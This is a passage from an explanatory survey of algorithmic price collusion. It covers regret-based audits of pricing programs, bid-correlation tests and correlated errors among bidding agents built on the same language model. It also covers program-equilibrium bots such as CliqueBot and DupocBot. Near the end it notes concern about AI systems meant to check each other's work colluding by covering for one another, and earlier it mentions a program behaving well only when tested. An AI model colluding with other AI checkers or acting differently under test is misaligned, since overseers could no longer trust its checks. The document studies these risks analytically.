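4. The auditor repeats this for every cost the seller might plausibly have, and keeps the lowest regret.
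5. The auditor adds a margin of error. The seller passes if the total is at most twice a target level.

The second step estimates demand correctly on average. Suppose seller 1 charges 0.60 in 95% of rounds and 0.50 in the other 5%, while seller 2 stays at 0.66. Over 1,000 rounds, seller 1 charges 0.50 about 50 times and makes about 22 sales at that price. The auditor counts each as 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20 sales, for a total of about 440, or 0.44 per round, which is the true demand at 0.50. The auditor can then calculate that seller 1 would have earned 0.177 per round at 0.50, compared with 0.171 at 0.60.

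Each random draw works as a small intervention on the seller's own price, so the auditor doesn't need to know the rival's prices or what else affected demand. The seller could cheat by logging false probabilities, but Hartline and colleagues note that cryptography can prove the draws were genuine. Market data also has an advantage over laboratory tests of the kind Harrington suggested, because a program could behave well only during a test, and Hartline and colleagues cite Volkswagen's emissions scandal as a warning.

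A seller whose program doesn't randomise can add a small chance of picking any price uniformly at random. This costs some profit, and the cost counts as regret. Rarer experiments cost less but make the estimates noisier, so the audit needs more rounds. The number that is enough is

T = 2 ln(2k²/α) × (k p̄ / r)² × (1/π + 1)²

where *k* is the number of price levels, p̄ the highest price, *r* the target regret, π the lowest probability the seller gives any price, and α the chance of a wrong verdict.

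Suppose the example market has 19 price levels from 0.05 to 0.95. To fail a colluding seller 1, whose regret is 0.006, the target has to be 0.003. An honest seller that gives each price a probability of at least 0.2% then has about 0.0025 of regret from random prices alone, which is just within the target. For 95% confidence, the formula gives about 170 trillion rounds. With a tenth as many, even the honest seller would fail, because the margin of error alone would exceed the pass mark.

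The formula allows for any pattern of demand, however misleading, so a test that assumed steadier conditions could need fewer rounds. The audit also works better where products are nearly identical, because a colluder could then almost double its sales by undercutting. A target of 0.15 might be enough there, and with a 1% minimum probability the requirement drops to about 3 billion rounds. Hartline and colleagues acknowledge that the method suits online markets with very frequent transactions; a seller who changes prices weekly could never complete the audit.

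### Assuming the worst about untried prices

Requiring sellers to try every price is also awkward because a shop may prefer 2.99 to 3.00, or avoid the number 13. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, let sellers skip prices. For a price the seller never tried, the auditor uses the estimated demand at the next lower price the seller did try, or the maximum possible demand if it tried no lower price. Demand doesn't rise with price, so this can't understate what the seller might have sold. The result is *pessimistic calibrated regret*, the highest regret consistent with the log.

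The change helps more with low prices than with high ones. At the competitive prices, seller 1 earns 0.159. It can skip testing prices up to 0.25, because selling to every buyer at 0.25 would earn only 0.15. But if it never charges more than 0.50, the auditor has to assume that 0.95 would sell as often as 0.50 and earn 0.34. A competitive seller that never tests higher prices would therefore fail the audit. Hartline and colleagues prove that no audit can be more lenient about missing data and reliably catch sellers with high regret. They put the burden of proof on the seller, which has to experiment enough to show that its regret is low.

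They also show that best-in-hindsight regret fails even when nobody has private information. Many algorithms that minimise it are *mean-based*, meaning they rarely choose a price whose total profit so far is well below another's. Because such a learner reacts late, an opponent could keep its own price high until the learner's totals favour a high price, then undercut it. The learner would keep charging the high price until its totals no longer favoured it.

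Hartline and colleagues construct a market with steady demand in which one seller can steer a rival that uses any mean-based learner. For a fixed share of rounds, both charge more than the competitive price, and both earn more on average than in any correlated equilibrium. Yet the best-in-hindsight regret of both sellers approaches zero, so an auditor using that measure would pass them. At least one would fail an audit of calibrated regret, because if both passed, their history would approach a correlated equilibrium, where they couldn't both earn this much.

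### Pretending to have higher costs

A competitive seller with high costs would also charge a high price. In the example, charging 0.60 against a rival's 0.66 is the best reply for a seller whose cost is about 0.26 instead of 0.10. Seller 2's collusive price would be a best reply if its cost were 0.38 instead of 0.20. Since the fourth step of the audit uses the plausible cost most favourable to the seller, both sellers would pass if the plausible range included these higher costs.

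A seller that would fail the audit at its true cost can pass if the auditor doesn't know that cost, even when nobody lies. Hartline and colleagues ran two Q-learning sellers without memory of past prices 100 times, for a million rounds each time, and gave each program its true cost. Most runs ended at prices of 0.60 and 0.65. Seller 1's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost of 0.1, but only about 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.3. With an illustrative regret limit of 0.006, seller 1 would fail if the auditor knew its true cost and pass if the auditor found 0.3 plausible.

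They reply that regulators already have this problem with human sellers, and that an investigation can narrow the range. In legal terms, a failed audit would be a per se violation, while the inquiry into costs would fall under the rule of reason. Companies that sell pricing software could also log the costs their customers enter.

Investigating a seller's costs is easier than establishing what it would have done if its rival had acted differently, because an auditor can check many costs against invoices. But the audit assumes that a seller's cost is the same in every round. For a hotel, the real cost of selling a room today includes losing the chance to sell it for more tomorrow, which changes daily and appears on no invoice. A hotel could therefore defend a wide range of costs, so the audit would be weak in one of the industries where pricing software has caused the most concern.

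### A rival that never reacts

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* raises a different objection, because its learner, facing an unresponsive rival, has no calibrated regret and still charges a high price. In the paper's main model, the cheaper seller gets every customer, costs are zero and the highest possible price is 1, so competition should push prices almost to zero.

Suppose the rival draws its price uniformly between 0 and 1 every round. If the learner charges *p*, it makes the sale with probability 1 − p and earns p(1 − p) on average, so it settles on a price of one half and earns a quarter. The rival makes the sale when it draws a price below one half. This happens half the time, at an average price of a quarter, so the rival earns an eighth. Customers pay 3/8 on average in a market where they should pay almost nothing.

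The random seller can earn more by choosing its distribution carefully. In the paper's numerical results, the best distribution produces an average price of about 0.74, and each seller earns about half of that. If the learner minimises calibrated regret, neither seller could gain more than a negligible amount by switching algorithms. The paper therefore questions the economists' view that high prices come either from threats or from a failure to optimise.

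An audit of both sellers would catch the random one. In the uniform example, it earns 1/8 but could have earned nearly 1/2 by always charging slightly less than the learner, so its regret is about 3/8. Hartline and colleagues make this argument, and it holds as long as every seller must pass the audit. A regulator who audited only sellers with learning algorithms would clear the learner and never examine the random seller, which is responsible for the scheme but could carry out its part with just a printed list of random prices.

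Hartline adds that a regulator may struggle to distinguish a seller that manipulates the market from one that sets prices naively, and concludes that the rules must cover both. He answers the claim that both sellers are optimising by arguing that regulation needs to curtail optimising over the repeated game, where a seller considers how others will adapt. The principle that optimising isn't collusion therefore protects only sellers who optimise one round at a time.

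### Independence or individual optimality

The auditor never asks whether a seller's prices depend on its rival's. A seller can react to every move its rival makes and pass, or ignore its rival completely and fail:

| Seller in the book market | Reacts to its rival's prices? | Calibrated regret |
|---|---|---|
| Charges 12 and would punish any cut | Yes | High |
| Matches a discount to 8 to keep its customers | Yes | None |
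| Charges 12 out of habit | No | High |
| Charges 12 because it runs the same deterministic bandit as its rival | No | High |
| Agreed by phone that both would charge 8 | No | None |

The fourth row shows an advantage of the method, since both the forced-cut test and a ban on using rivals' prices miss those sellers. The conduct in the last row is price fixing under the agreement test that US courts apply, but it doesn't harm customers in this market.

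The audit enforces only a narrow part of independence. It forbids a seller to depend on its rivals' future reactions, because a seller that keeps its price up for fear of retaliation will have regret. It also forbids much else. If seller 1 in the two-product market charged 0.30 as a favour to its customers while seller 2 charged 0.55, seller 1's regret would be about 0.04, more than six times its regret when it colludes. A shop that offers low introductory prices or holds back stock for a busier week could also fail, because the formula counts only the profit from the current round.

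Hartline and colleagues accept that a seller can fail the audit without having colluded. They argue that sellers use pricing programs to make money, good algorithms are easy to obtain, and a program that optimises badly serves no reasonable business purpose. This argument holds for a program that learns poorly, but not for a shop that has a reason to charge less. Hartline's 2026 review openly leaves the definition of collusion unsettled and instead proposes to regulate "competitive behavior", which a seller can display alone.

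*The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* goes further and argues that the two goals conflict. Its proof starts from a learner with three options, whose payoffs depend on how its opponent behaves:

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent's first behaviour | ½ | −1 | 0 |
| Opponent's second behaviour | −1 | 1 | 0 |

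Suppose the opponent behaves the first way for 50 rounds and the second way for another 50. A learner that must never have calibrated regret has to choose option 1 throughout the first half, because the opponent might never change, and it earns 25. In the second half it can choose option 1 at most 25 more times, or it would regret not having chosen option 3. It can't choose option 3 in that half, because option 2 pays more. So it chooses option 2 at least 25 times and finishes with at least 25. No single option would have earned more than zero over the 100 rounds.

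The learner earned the difference because its choices tracked its opponent's, although it observed only payoffs. The paper extends this to learners that play each other. For any learner without calibrated regret, and any opponent from a broad class that changes its behaviour gradually, there are games in which each player's choices continue to reveal valuable information about the other's. A regulator can't guarantee both that sellers pass the audit and that their prices reveal nothing useful about their rivals.

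By the paper's own account, the result concerns specially constructed games. In Nisan and Zerah's market, sellers that minimise calibrated regret settle close to one competitive price, so their choices contain little valuable information. The conflict therefore doesn't show that a ban on implicit exchanges of information would prevent competition in a typical market.

The same paper mentions *safe harbours*, which exempt a seller from further scrutiny if it passes a statistical test. A safe harbour seems a better use of the audit than a per se ban. Low regret at a well-established cost is strong evidence that fear of retaliation isn't keeping a price high, but high regret has too many innocent causes to justify a penalty by itself. A safe harbour would need exceptions, because bidders whose random variations are correlated can sometimes pass a regret audit, as Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026)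 found in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*.

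## Bidding agents built on the same model

An auditor calculates calibrated regret from one seller's records, whereas investigators of rigged auctions compare bidders with each other. In *Deciding Between Competition and Collusion*, Bajari and Ye (2003) proposed testing whether two firms' bids are independent after allowing for costs that everyone in the industry can observe. Firms whose bidding agents run on the same language model could fail such a test without agreeing on anything or even knowing that they share a model.

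### Comparing two firms' bids

Bajari and Ye studied contracts to seal road surfaces in Minnesota and the Dakotas, which go to the lowest bidder. Bids naturally move together in such auctions, because a difficult project costs every firm more. The test removes common causes of this kind first:

1. Predict each firm's bid from public information. Bajari and Ye used an engineer's cost estimate, the firm's distance from the site, how busy it was, its experience in the state, and the position of its rivals.
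2. Subtract the prediction from the actual bid. The remainder, or *residual*, should reflect only what the firm privately knows about its own costs.
3. Calculate the correlation *r* between two firms' residuals on the *n* contracts that both bid for.
4. Calculate z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)) × √(n − 3). If the residuals are independent, z lies outside ±1.96 only about 5% of the time.

Four of 23 pairs of firms failed the test, when chance would produce about one failure. Three of the four pairs rarely bid against each other. The fourth pair had bid against each other 67 times, with a correlation of −0.52 (z = −4.66). Phony bidding would produce a negative correlation, because one firm bids high on purpose whenever the other bids to win. The owner of one of these firms had received a prison sentence for bid rigging in the 1980s. Bajari and Ye still judged competition far more likely, because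 collusion would have implied profit margins that two industry experts found implausible.

The test can flag independent bidders and miss colluding ones. In an early version, Bajari and Ye left out bidders' experience in the state, and many pairs looked suspicious until contractors explained that knowing the local rules matters. A cartel whose members all bid 1.1 times their competitive bids would pass, because multiplying independent bids by a constant leaves them independent.

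Real cartels can pass the test too. Road builders in the Swiss canton of Ticino rigged every contract from 1999 to 2005 at weekly meetings. Imhof applied the test to their bids in *Econometric Tests to Detect Bid-rigging Cartels* (2017) and found no significant correlation for 89% of pairs of firms. When Imhof looked only at contracts that one firm in the pair won while the other bid to lose, 69% of pairs failed. Kawai and Nakabayashi describe firms that passed a test for bid rigging after a compliance intervention, although they had apparently kept colluding and hidden the evidence.

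Investigators can use a different kind of screen without knowing the firms' costs. In *Robust Screens for Noncompetitive Bidding in Procurement Auctions* (2022), Chassang, Kawai and colleagues examined about 85,000 Japanese public-works auctions and found surprisingly few losing bids just above the winning one. The winners could therefore have charged slightly more and still won. If a competitive firm raised all its bids by 1%, it should lose at least about 1% of the contracts it would have won. Otherwise it would have earned more by bidding higher, whatever its costs.

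This resembles a regret audit but is easier to carry out. The Japanese authorities publish every bid, so an investigator can count how often a different bid would have won, and the firm doesn't need to randomise. Correlated costs don't cause false alarms, because Chassang and colleagues let firms' costs and information depend on each other in any way, though they assume that winning a contract doesn't change a firm's later costs. The gap above the winning bid disappeared in three of four suspected cartels once Japan's competition authority began investigating. Firms in the fourth initially denied the charges and seem to have continued colluding for a while.

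### The highest of two bids

Consider an auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays its bid. Two bidders take part, and each one's bid is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. That describes each bidder's *marginal distribution*, the pattern of its bids taken alone. The seller's revenue also depends on the *joint distribution*, the pattern of the two bids taken together:

- If the two bids are always equal, the highest bid is just the common bid, which averages 1/2.
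- If they are independent, both are below *x* with probability *x*², and the highest averages 2/3.
- If they move oppositely, so that one is *b* and the other 1 − *b*, the highest is equally likely to fall anywhere between 1/2 and 1. It averages 3/4.

A second bidder helps the seller by sometimes bidding more than the first, which never happens if the two always bid the same amount. The seller loses a quarter of its revenue when bids go from independent to equal, even though neither bidder bids less on average.

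Bidders who took turns bidding high would help the seller, as long as each bidder's marginal distribution of bids stayed the same. A cartel of road contractors can still profit from taking turns because its phony bids raise the members' average bid.

Bidders don't always gain when the seller loses. Xu and colleagues give an example in which the item is worth 1 to each of the two bidders and a third bidder always offers 0.9. If the two bidders' bids move together rather than independently, they beat 0.9 in 10% of auctions instead of 19%, and their combined profit falls from 0.0093 to 0.0050. But in Xu and colleagues' simulations where every bidder's bids varied unpredictably, the correlated bidders gained in every configuration tested.

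Correlation can hurt shoppers in a similar way. Suppose two firms use programs to decide which customers need a discount, and each program is right 80% of the time. A customer who can afford only the discounted price gets it from at least one firm 96% of the time if the programs' errors are independent, but 80% of the time if the programs are identical. A customer who would pay full price gets a mistaken discount 36% of the time if the errors are independent and 20% if the programs are identical. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (Jo, Creel and colleagues, 2025) proves for a market of this kind that consumers lose as errors become more correlated, even if each firm's accuracy stays the same. A firm may even prefer a less accurate program because its errors match a rival's. The paper suggests that courts could treat such a choice as a plus factor.

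Firms that share an algorithm can also end up worse off. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two employers that hire one after the other from the same applicants. Each can rank the applicants with its own recruiters or with a more accurate algorithm available to both. If both use the algorithm and the first employer hires the top applicant, the second has to hire the next one on the same list, although a separate ranking might have corrected the list's mistakes. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that both employers can have good reason to adopt the algorithm and still hire worse people on average than if neither had. The damage may be limited, though. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a bound on the loss in one model of a hiring market and finds no grave risk to overall welfare there.

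### What one bidder's record can show

Xu and colleagues split every bid into a part predictable from public information and an unexplained remainder. They then compare two markets in which each bidder's remainders have the same distribution and are independent across auctions. The markets differ only in that the bidders' remainders are independent of each other in the first and correlated in the second.

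A single bidder's record is then equally likely in either market, so any test that uses only that record must give each result equally often in both. If an auditor sets the test to accuse 5% of honest bidders, it will also accuse 5% of correlated ones, however long the record is. The test's *power*, its chance of catching a real breach, therefore equals its false-positive rate. On the same simulated data, comparing pairs of bidders reliably detected the correlation.

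The proof takes one line because the assumptions already contain most of the result. Auditing one agent at a time could still expose a cartel that changed its members' individual bids. It could also expose bidders whose common influence lasts from one auction to the next, because each bidder's remainders would then resemble its own earlier ones. Xu and colleagues write that every empirical detection method they know of in research on algorithmic collusion examines one agent's prices. But cartel investigators have compared pairs for decades, as they acknowledge, so the result is mainly an argument against auditing agents one at a time.

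The paper claims that a regret audit lenient enough to pass honest bidders who make random errors can also pass correlated bidders. Correlated bidders have calibrated regret because each could earn more by responding better to what they have in common. But random errors also cause regret, and correlation between the errors can reduce it. A bidder that accidentally bids too much wastes the whole excess if its rival bids normally, but needs part of it to win if the rival also bids too much. In one set of simulations, honest bidders had a regret of about 0.0084, and a correlation of 0.9 lowered it by 0.0060.

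The claim that correlation never raises regret above the honest level is a conjecture, which Xu and colleagues checked for several numbers of bidders and amounts of noise. The argument also assumes that the unexplained remainders are errors. If they reflect private information that honest bidders use well, those bidders will have little regret, and an auditor could set a stricter limit.

### Twenty models in one auction

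To test whether real language models produce such correlations, Xu and colleagues gave each of 20 models from 19 developers three different prompts, making 60 agents. The agents bid on the same simulated orders for 200 rounds at each of five temperatures, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. The researchers then removed from the bids whatever the orders' visible features could predict and correlated the residuals.

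| Correlation of residuals at temperature 0.3 | Two agents on the same model | Agents on different models |
|---|---|---|
| After allowing for two of the six order features | 0.110 | 0.023 |
| After allowing for all six, with squares and interactions | 0.053 | 0.0001 |

About half of the same-model correlation in the first row came from agents responding alike to features that the simpler analysis ignored. The remaining correlation is 0.053 (95% confidence interval 0.030 to 0.078). The agents never exchanged messages, so the shared model acts as a common cause. Copies that deliberately reason about each other could coordinate more closely, but the experiment didn't test this.

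The evidence is weaker than the interval suggests. With the stricter analysis, the interval excludes zero at only one of the five temperatures, 0.3. The averages for individual developers ranged from −0.05 to 0.17. Many of the models were small or old, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, so the results may not apply to the agents firms use now.

A correlation of 0.053 between bids would cost a seller very little. If two bids have the same average and normally distributed residuals with standard deviation σ, the higher bid is expected to exceed that average by σ√((1 − ρ)/π), where ρ is their correlation. The seller therefore gets 0.564σ above the average from independent bidders and about 0.549σ from same-model bidders.

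Higher temperatures weakened the correlation, from 0.070 at temperature 0 to roughly zero at 1.0 and above. Xu and colleagues tested this trend by shuffling the temperature labels within each developer's results, and found that a trend this strong would occur by chance about twice in a thousand tries (p = 0.002). A rank test on just the five averages gives p = 0.083, above the usual cutoff of 0.05. The shuffling test uses much more of the data, so the trend is probably real.

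The paper suggests that regulators could require a minimum temperature. Like the permanent random experiments that keep simple pricing programs competitive, this would have a drawback, because a firm would not welcome a rule that made its bids less precise. The spread of the bids grew from 10.1 to 18.1 as temperature rose, so part of the fall in correlation may just be extra noise diluting what the agents had in common.

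### Why measurements of correlation differ

Other researchers have found much stronger correlations between models. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast 568 yes-or-no questions whose answers were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, even though the models came from three different companies. Xu and colleagues explain the difference by saying that bids, unlike forecasts, have no right answer for all good models to approach.

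How Spiro measures errors probably matters as well. An error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two people who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, even if they had never met. An unexpected event also makes almost every forecaster wrong in the same direction. Spiro cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, so the models may still be unusually alike, but 0.77 doesn't measure how similar their reasoning is.

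In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues measured how often two models that are both wrong choose the same wrong answer. On a leaderboard of 71 models answering four-option questions, they did so 60% of the time, whereas picking wrong answers at random would give 33%. More accurate models agreed more often, even when they came from different developers. If that continues, firms may not gain much independence by buying models from different suppliers.

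*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed the same data, allowing some questions to be harder than others. Most of the excess correlation vanished, and some of it turned slightly negative. But the researchers had to infer each question's difficulty from the models' own answers, so if all the models share a blind spot, the questions it affects simply look hard. When the researchers analysed only OpenAI's models, those models looked nearly independent, and the correlation came back as the researchers added models from other companies.

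They also prove that, for any pattern of right and wrong answers, some set of hidden factors would make the models look independent. An investigator therefore has to decide beforehand which common causes are acceptable. Bajari and Ye faced the same choice when they added experience in the state to their predictions. If two bidding agents both overvalue urgent orders because they run on the same model, an investigator will find the resulting correlation in their bids only if urgency is left out of the predictors.

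### Honest bidders who already move together

Even with the right predictors, a test has to distinguish suspicious correlation from ordinary correlation. Xu and colleagues measured ordinary correlation on Ethereum, a public blockchain to which participants add one block of transactions at a time. Firms called builders bid to supply each block, and the participant whose turn it is can take the highest bid. The data cover 24 days, 39 bidders and 77,684 bids.

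Public information left 44.5% of the variation between bidders unexplained. Among pairs that met in at least 1,000 auctions, the most correlated 5% had residual correlations above 0.91. Many of these pairs were one operator bidding under several names, which is lawful. Removing the known pairs of this kind lowered the 5% cutoff to 0.81, and removing pairs that submitted bids at nearly the same time lowered it to 0.50. To accuse no more than 5% of the remaining pairs, an investigator would therefore need a threshold between 0.50 and 0.81, depending on which pairs are excluded. That is 20 to 32 times the threshold that sampling error alone would require.

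Collecting more data doesn't solve this. Xu and colleagues increased the number of auctions from 100 to 3,000 for 55 pairs with long shared records. The correlation that chance could produce fell from 0.15 to 0.03, but the observed correlation fell only from 0.91 to 0.89. They estimate that a group of five bidders with a correlation of about 0.50 could take 4.6% of the sellers' revenue.

These figures depend on treating the remaining pairs as honest, which nobody has verified. The threshold is too high if some of them were colluding, and 0.50 is too low if some of the pairs removed for their timing were genuine competitors. The builders don't use language models, so the data can't show how often shared models distort real auctions, but they do show that a correlation of 0.053 would go unnoticed in a market like this one.

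### Counting decision-makers

Five pairs of names on Ethereum bid with correlations of up to 0.992 and almost never displaced each other as the highest bidder. Each pair belonged to a single operator. An investigator looking for a conspiracy would have accused these pairs first. Xu and colleagues conclude that regulators should stop trying to use behaviour to distinguish conspiracy from shared operation, and should count the independent decision-makers in a market instead.

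They use the Herfindahl index, a standard measure of concentration that adds up the squares of the bidders' shares. Here a bidder's share is how often it had the leading bid. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of bidders with equal shares that would produce the same concentration.

| How the bidders are grouped | Groups | Herfindahl index | Equal-sized equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the names they bid under | 40 | 0.0655 | About 15 |
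| By known operator | 23 | 0.2277 | About 4.4 |
| By known operator and similar behaviour | 20 | 0.2782 | About 3.6 |

The difference between 15 bidders and 4.4 is large enough to matter to a seller or a regulator, and finding it doesn't require accusing anyone. But the table covers only one day. The records that link names to operators covered only 24 of the 48 builders in that day's fuller data, and one of the two sets of records can't identify a builder that has never won. Grouping by behaviour alone is unreliable. With one threshold, it split an operator's five names into separate groups and merged two operators that the records listed as distinct.

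It is also unclear how to count separate firms that use the same language model. Ownership records would count them individually, and grouping by behaviour might merge them, but the truth may lie in between. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.679 between the errors of agents built on the same model, and calculates that ten such agents are worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. The usual formula is

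effective number = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

With the correlation of 0.053 from the bidding experiment, the formula for averaging forecasts would count ten agents as 6.8 independent ones. But a seller wants the highest bid. If the residuals are normally distributed, ten bidders with that correlation raise the expected highest bid about as much as nine independent bidders would. A regulator would therefore need to know what the count will be used for, as well as which correlation to use.

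A low count wouldn't prove an illegal agreement. In *Regulating Collusion*, Chassang and Ortner (2022) suggest that regulators should encourage new firms to enter markets where prices look too high but nobody can prove a conspiracy. The count could help a regulator decide which markets need new entrants. However, a new firm might add less competition than its separate ownership suggests if its agent runs on the same model as everyone else's.

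## Programs that read each other's code

Two bidding agents built on the same language model can make similar bids without taking each other into account. They could depend on each other more closely if each had information that the other was a copy, as the two booksellers' programs do when both return 12 even though the sellers meet for only one week.

In Prisoner's Dilemma terms, charging 12 is "cooperating" and charging 8 is "defecting", although here the sellers cooperate at their customers' expense.

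### Superrationality

Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, describes putting the dilemma to twenty friends by letter. Each friend chose once, without consulting anyone, and that choice applied to their pairings with all nineteen others. In each pair, two cooperators got $3 each and two defectors got $1 each. If only one defected, the defector got $5 and the cooperator got nothing. Everyone would therefore have received $57 if all had cooperated and $19 if all had defected. Fourteen friends defected and received $43 each, while the six cooperators received $15 each.

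Hofstadter had expected most of them to cooperate. If reasoning alone settles the question, he argued, equally good reasoners must reach the same answer, just as two schoolchildren in different states who divide 507 by 13 both get 39. The players would then get either $57 each or $19 each. This holds even if the other players' answers are already sealed in envelopes. A child who corrects her answer from 49 to 39 will now expect to find 39 in the other children's envelopes, though her correction doesn't change what they wrote.

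Hofstadter calls players *superrational* if they reason this way, rely on each other to do so, rely on each other to rely on it, and so on. His friends were not superrational. One felt like cooperating about a third of the time, took this as an estimate of how many others would cooperate, and defected because that paid more. Hofstadter's argument covers only people who all accept it, so the experiment shows how rarely people meet that condition but doesn't refute the argument. Identical programs with identical inputs don't need this mutual reliance, because they are certain to return the same answer.

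### Depending on the same function

In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) explain this kind of dependence using two calculators that both show 7336 when adding 6288 and 1048. Neither calculator causes the other's result, and they needn't have a common origin, since humans and aliens could have invented them separately. Yudkowsky and Soares say that both results *subjunctively depend* on the function that the calculators compute. By contrast, if both calculators happen to be pink, their colours match but don't depend on anything they share.

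A functional decision theorist treats a choice as the output of a function and asks which output would be best given everything else that computes the same function. For the two copies in the book market, the best output is 12.

The distinction helps to tell whether prices match because of a drought or because of shared code. Suppose sellers A and B run different programs, and a drought leads both to charge 12. If A's program had returned 8 on the same data, B's would still have returned 12. But if A and B ran the same program and it had returned 8, both would have charged 8.

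A causal decision theorist charges 8 because that earns more whatever the other copy charges, but the copies end up poorer this way. Yudkowsky and Soares report the standard reply to an equivalent puzzle, which is that some situations reward irrationality, just as someone could set up a situation that rewards people for choosing whichever option comes first in the alphabet. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that their puzzle rewards agents for what they choose, not for how they reach the choice, so a rational agent is free to choose the option that pays.

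To evaluate an output under functional decision theory, an agent has to work out what would follow if a function returned something it doesn't return. This is like asking what would follow if 6288 + 1048 were not 7336. Yudkowsky and Soares call this problem the theory's main drawback. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, add that nobody can yet say how an agent could learn such effects from observation and experiment, even in principle.

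A regulator doesn't have to settle this dispute, because a program can charge 12 to its copies whether or not doing so is rational. The program's owner doesn't have to settle it either. If rivals will read the program before setting their prices, the owner's choice of program causally affects those prices, and even a causal decision theorist would take that into account.

### Program equilibrium

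Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, analyses that choice. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, credit the basic idea to a 1988 paper by Howard. In the book market it works like this:

1. Each owner submits a program.
2. Each program receives the text of the other as input.
3. Each returns a price, and both prices take effect at once.

Two programs form a *program equilibrium* if neither owner could earn more by submitting a different program while the other's stayed the same.

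Tennenholtz's main example is a program, later named CliqueBot, that charges 12 if the other program's text is identical to its own and 8 otherwise. If both owners submit it, each earns 4. An owner who submits anything else against it faces a price of 8 and earns at most 2. Charging 12 is therefore stable in a one-week market, although the only ordinary equilibrium there is for both to charge 8.

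Tennenholtz proves that programs of this type can also support any combination of independent, possibly random, choices that gives each player at least what the others can't stop it from earning. In the book market that minimum is 2. Two programs could therefore have A charge 8 with probability two-thirds while B always charges 12, which earns A about 5.3 and B exactly 2. Both charging 8 is still an equilibrium too, so letting sellers read each other's code doesn't determine the price.

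Human sellers have long made similar commitments. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives the example of a shop's promise to match its competitors' prices, which can make the monopoly price the best choice for every seller. Suppose seller A posts a price of 12 and promises to match any lower one. If seller B posts 8, both sell at 8 and earn 2 each. A earns as much as if it had posted 8 itself, while B would have earned 4 at a price of 12, so B gains nothing by cutting its price.

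CliqueBot is fragile because one extra space in either copy's text makes both copies charge 8. Owners would have to agree on the exact text or get it from the same supplier, and an investigator could look for evidence of either.

### Cooperating on the strength of a proof

*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies programs that can cooperate without having matching text. One of them, DUPOC or DupocBot (short for "defect unless proof of cooperation"), searches for a mathematical proof, up to a maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it. In the book market, it charges 12 if it finds a proof that its rival will charge 12, and otherwise charges 8. No rival can exploit it, because a sound proof system never proves a false prediction.

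Two DupocBots cooperate with each other if the maximum proof length is large enough, even though each seems to need a proof about a program that itself must find a proof before it cooperates. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science students and faculty what would happen, about 95% guessed that both proof searches would fail.

The reason is a version of *Löb's theorem*. If a proof system can show that a proof of some statement would make the statement true, then it can prove the statement. "Both programs charge 12" fits this description, because each DupocBot charges 12 if it finds a proof of it. The argument goes roughly as follows:

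1. Write a sentence, S, that reads "if S has a proof, both programs charge 12". Logic allows a sentence to refer to itself in this way.
2. Suppose S has a proof. A program can check that proof, so there is also a proof that S has a proof. Combining this with what S states gives a proof that both programs charge 12.
3. Both DupocBots would find that proof and charge 12. So if S has a proof, both charge 12. That is exactly what S states, so S is true.
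4. Steps 1 to 3 are themselves a proof of S. Since S has a proof, both programs charge 12.

This argument has a fixed length, so the programs don't have to reason about each other's reasoning forever. Critch and colleagues' simple version checks every possible string in alphabetical order, which would take far too long. But a designer can put the right proof first, and the search then takes a fraction of a second.

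CUPOD, or CupodBot, reverses the rule and cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. The same argument shows that two CupodBots defect against each other, even though they cooperate by default.

DupocBot also charges 12 when its rival is a program that always charges 12, or a differently written program that it can prove will charge 12. If the rival's code is too complicated to analyse, DupocBot charges 8. Sellers who face DupocBots therefore have a commercial reason to write code that their competitors can easily read.

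### DupocBot against CupodBot

Critch and colleagues conjectured that DupocBot would defect against CupodBot and CupodBot would cooperate, but couldn't prove it. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves the conjecture for a specific proof system.

CupodBot is DupocBot with the two actions swapped throughout. The proof system has one symbol for action 0 and another for action 1, but no axiom fixes which is which. Swapping the symbols in any valid proof therefore gives another valid proof of the same length. The two programs' searches succeed or fail together, so the programs always take opposite actions. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects. In the book market, DupocBot would charge 8 and earn 6, while CupodBot would charge 12 and earn 1.

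Duclaux and colleagues used Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can verify, to check this and their other results about programs. The formalisation has about 159,000 lines and took about two months. AI agents wrote most of it, following the researchers' design.

### How much a program needs to know

Real competitors rarely see all of each other's code. They may know only which supplier a rival uses, or how its program has behaved so far. Duclaux and colleagues model this *partial transparency* by giving each program probabilities for which program it faces. They are mainly concerned with AI systems meant to check each other's work, where cooperation would mean covering for each other.

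Their experiments use eight short programs, including DupocBot, CupodBot, one that always cooperates and one that always defects. Two cooperators earn 2 each, two defectors earn 0, and a defector paired with a cooperator earns 3 while the cooperator loses 1. Three settings define each experiment:

- *Transparency* is the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the information removes. Eight equally likely programs mean 3 bits of uncertainty, so a transparency of 0.5 removes 1.5 bits.
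- *Caution* is the probability a program requires before it cooperates. At 0.8, it must put at least 80% probability on opponents that it would cooperate with if it knew who they were.
- The information can blur together either programs that behave alike or programs whose code looks alike.

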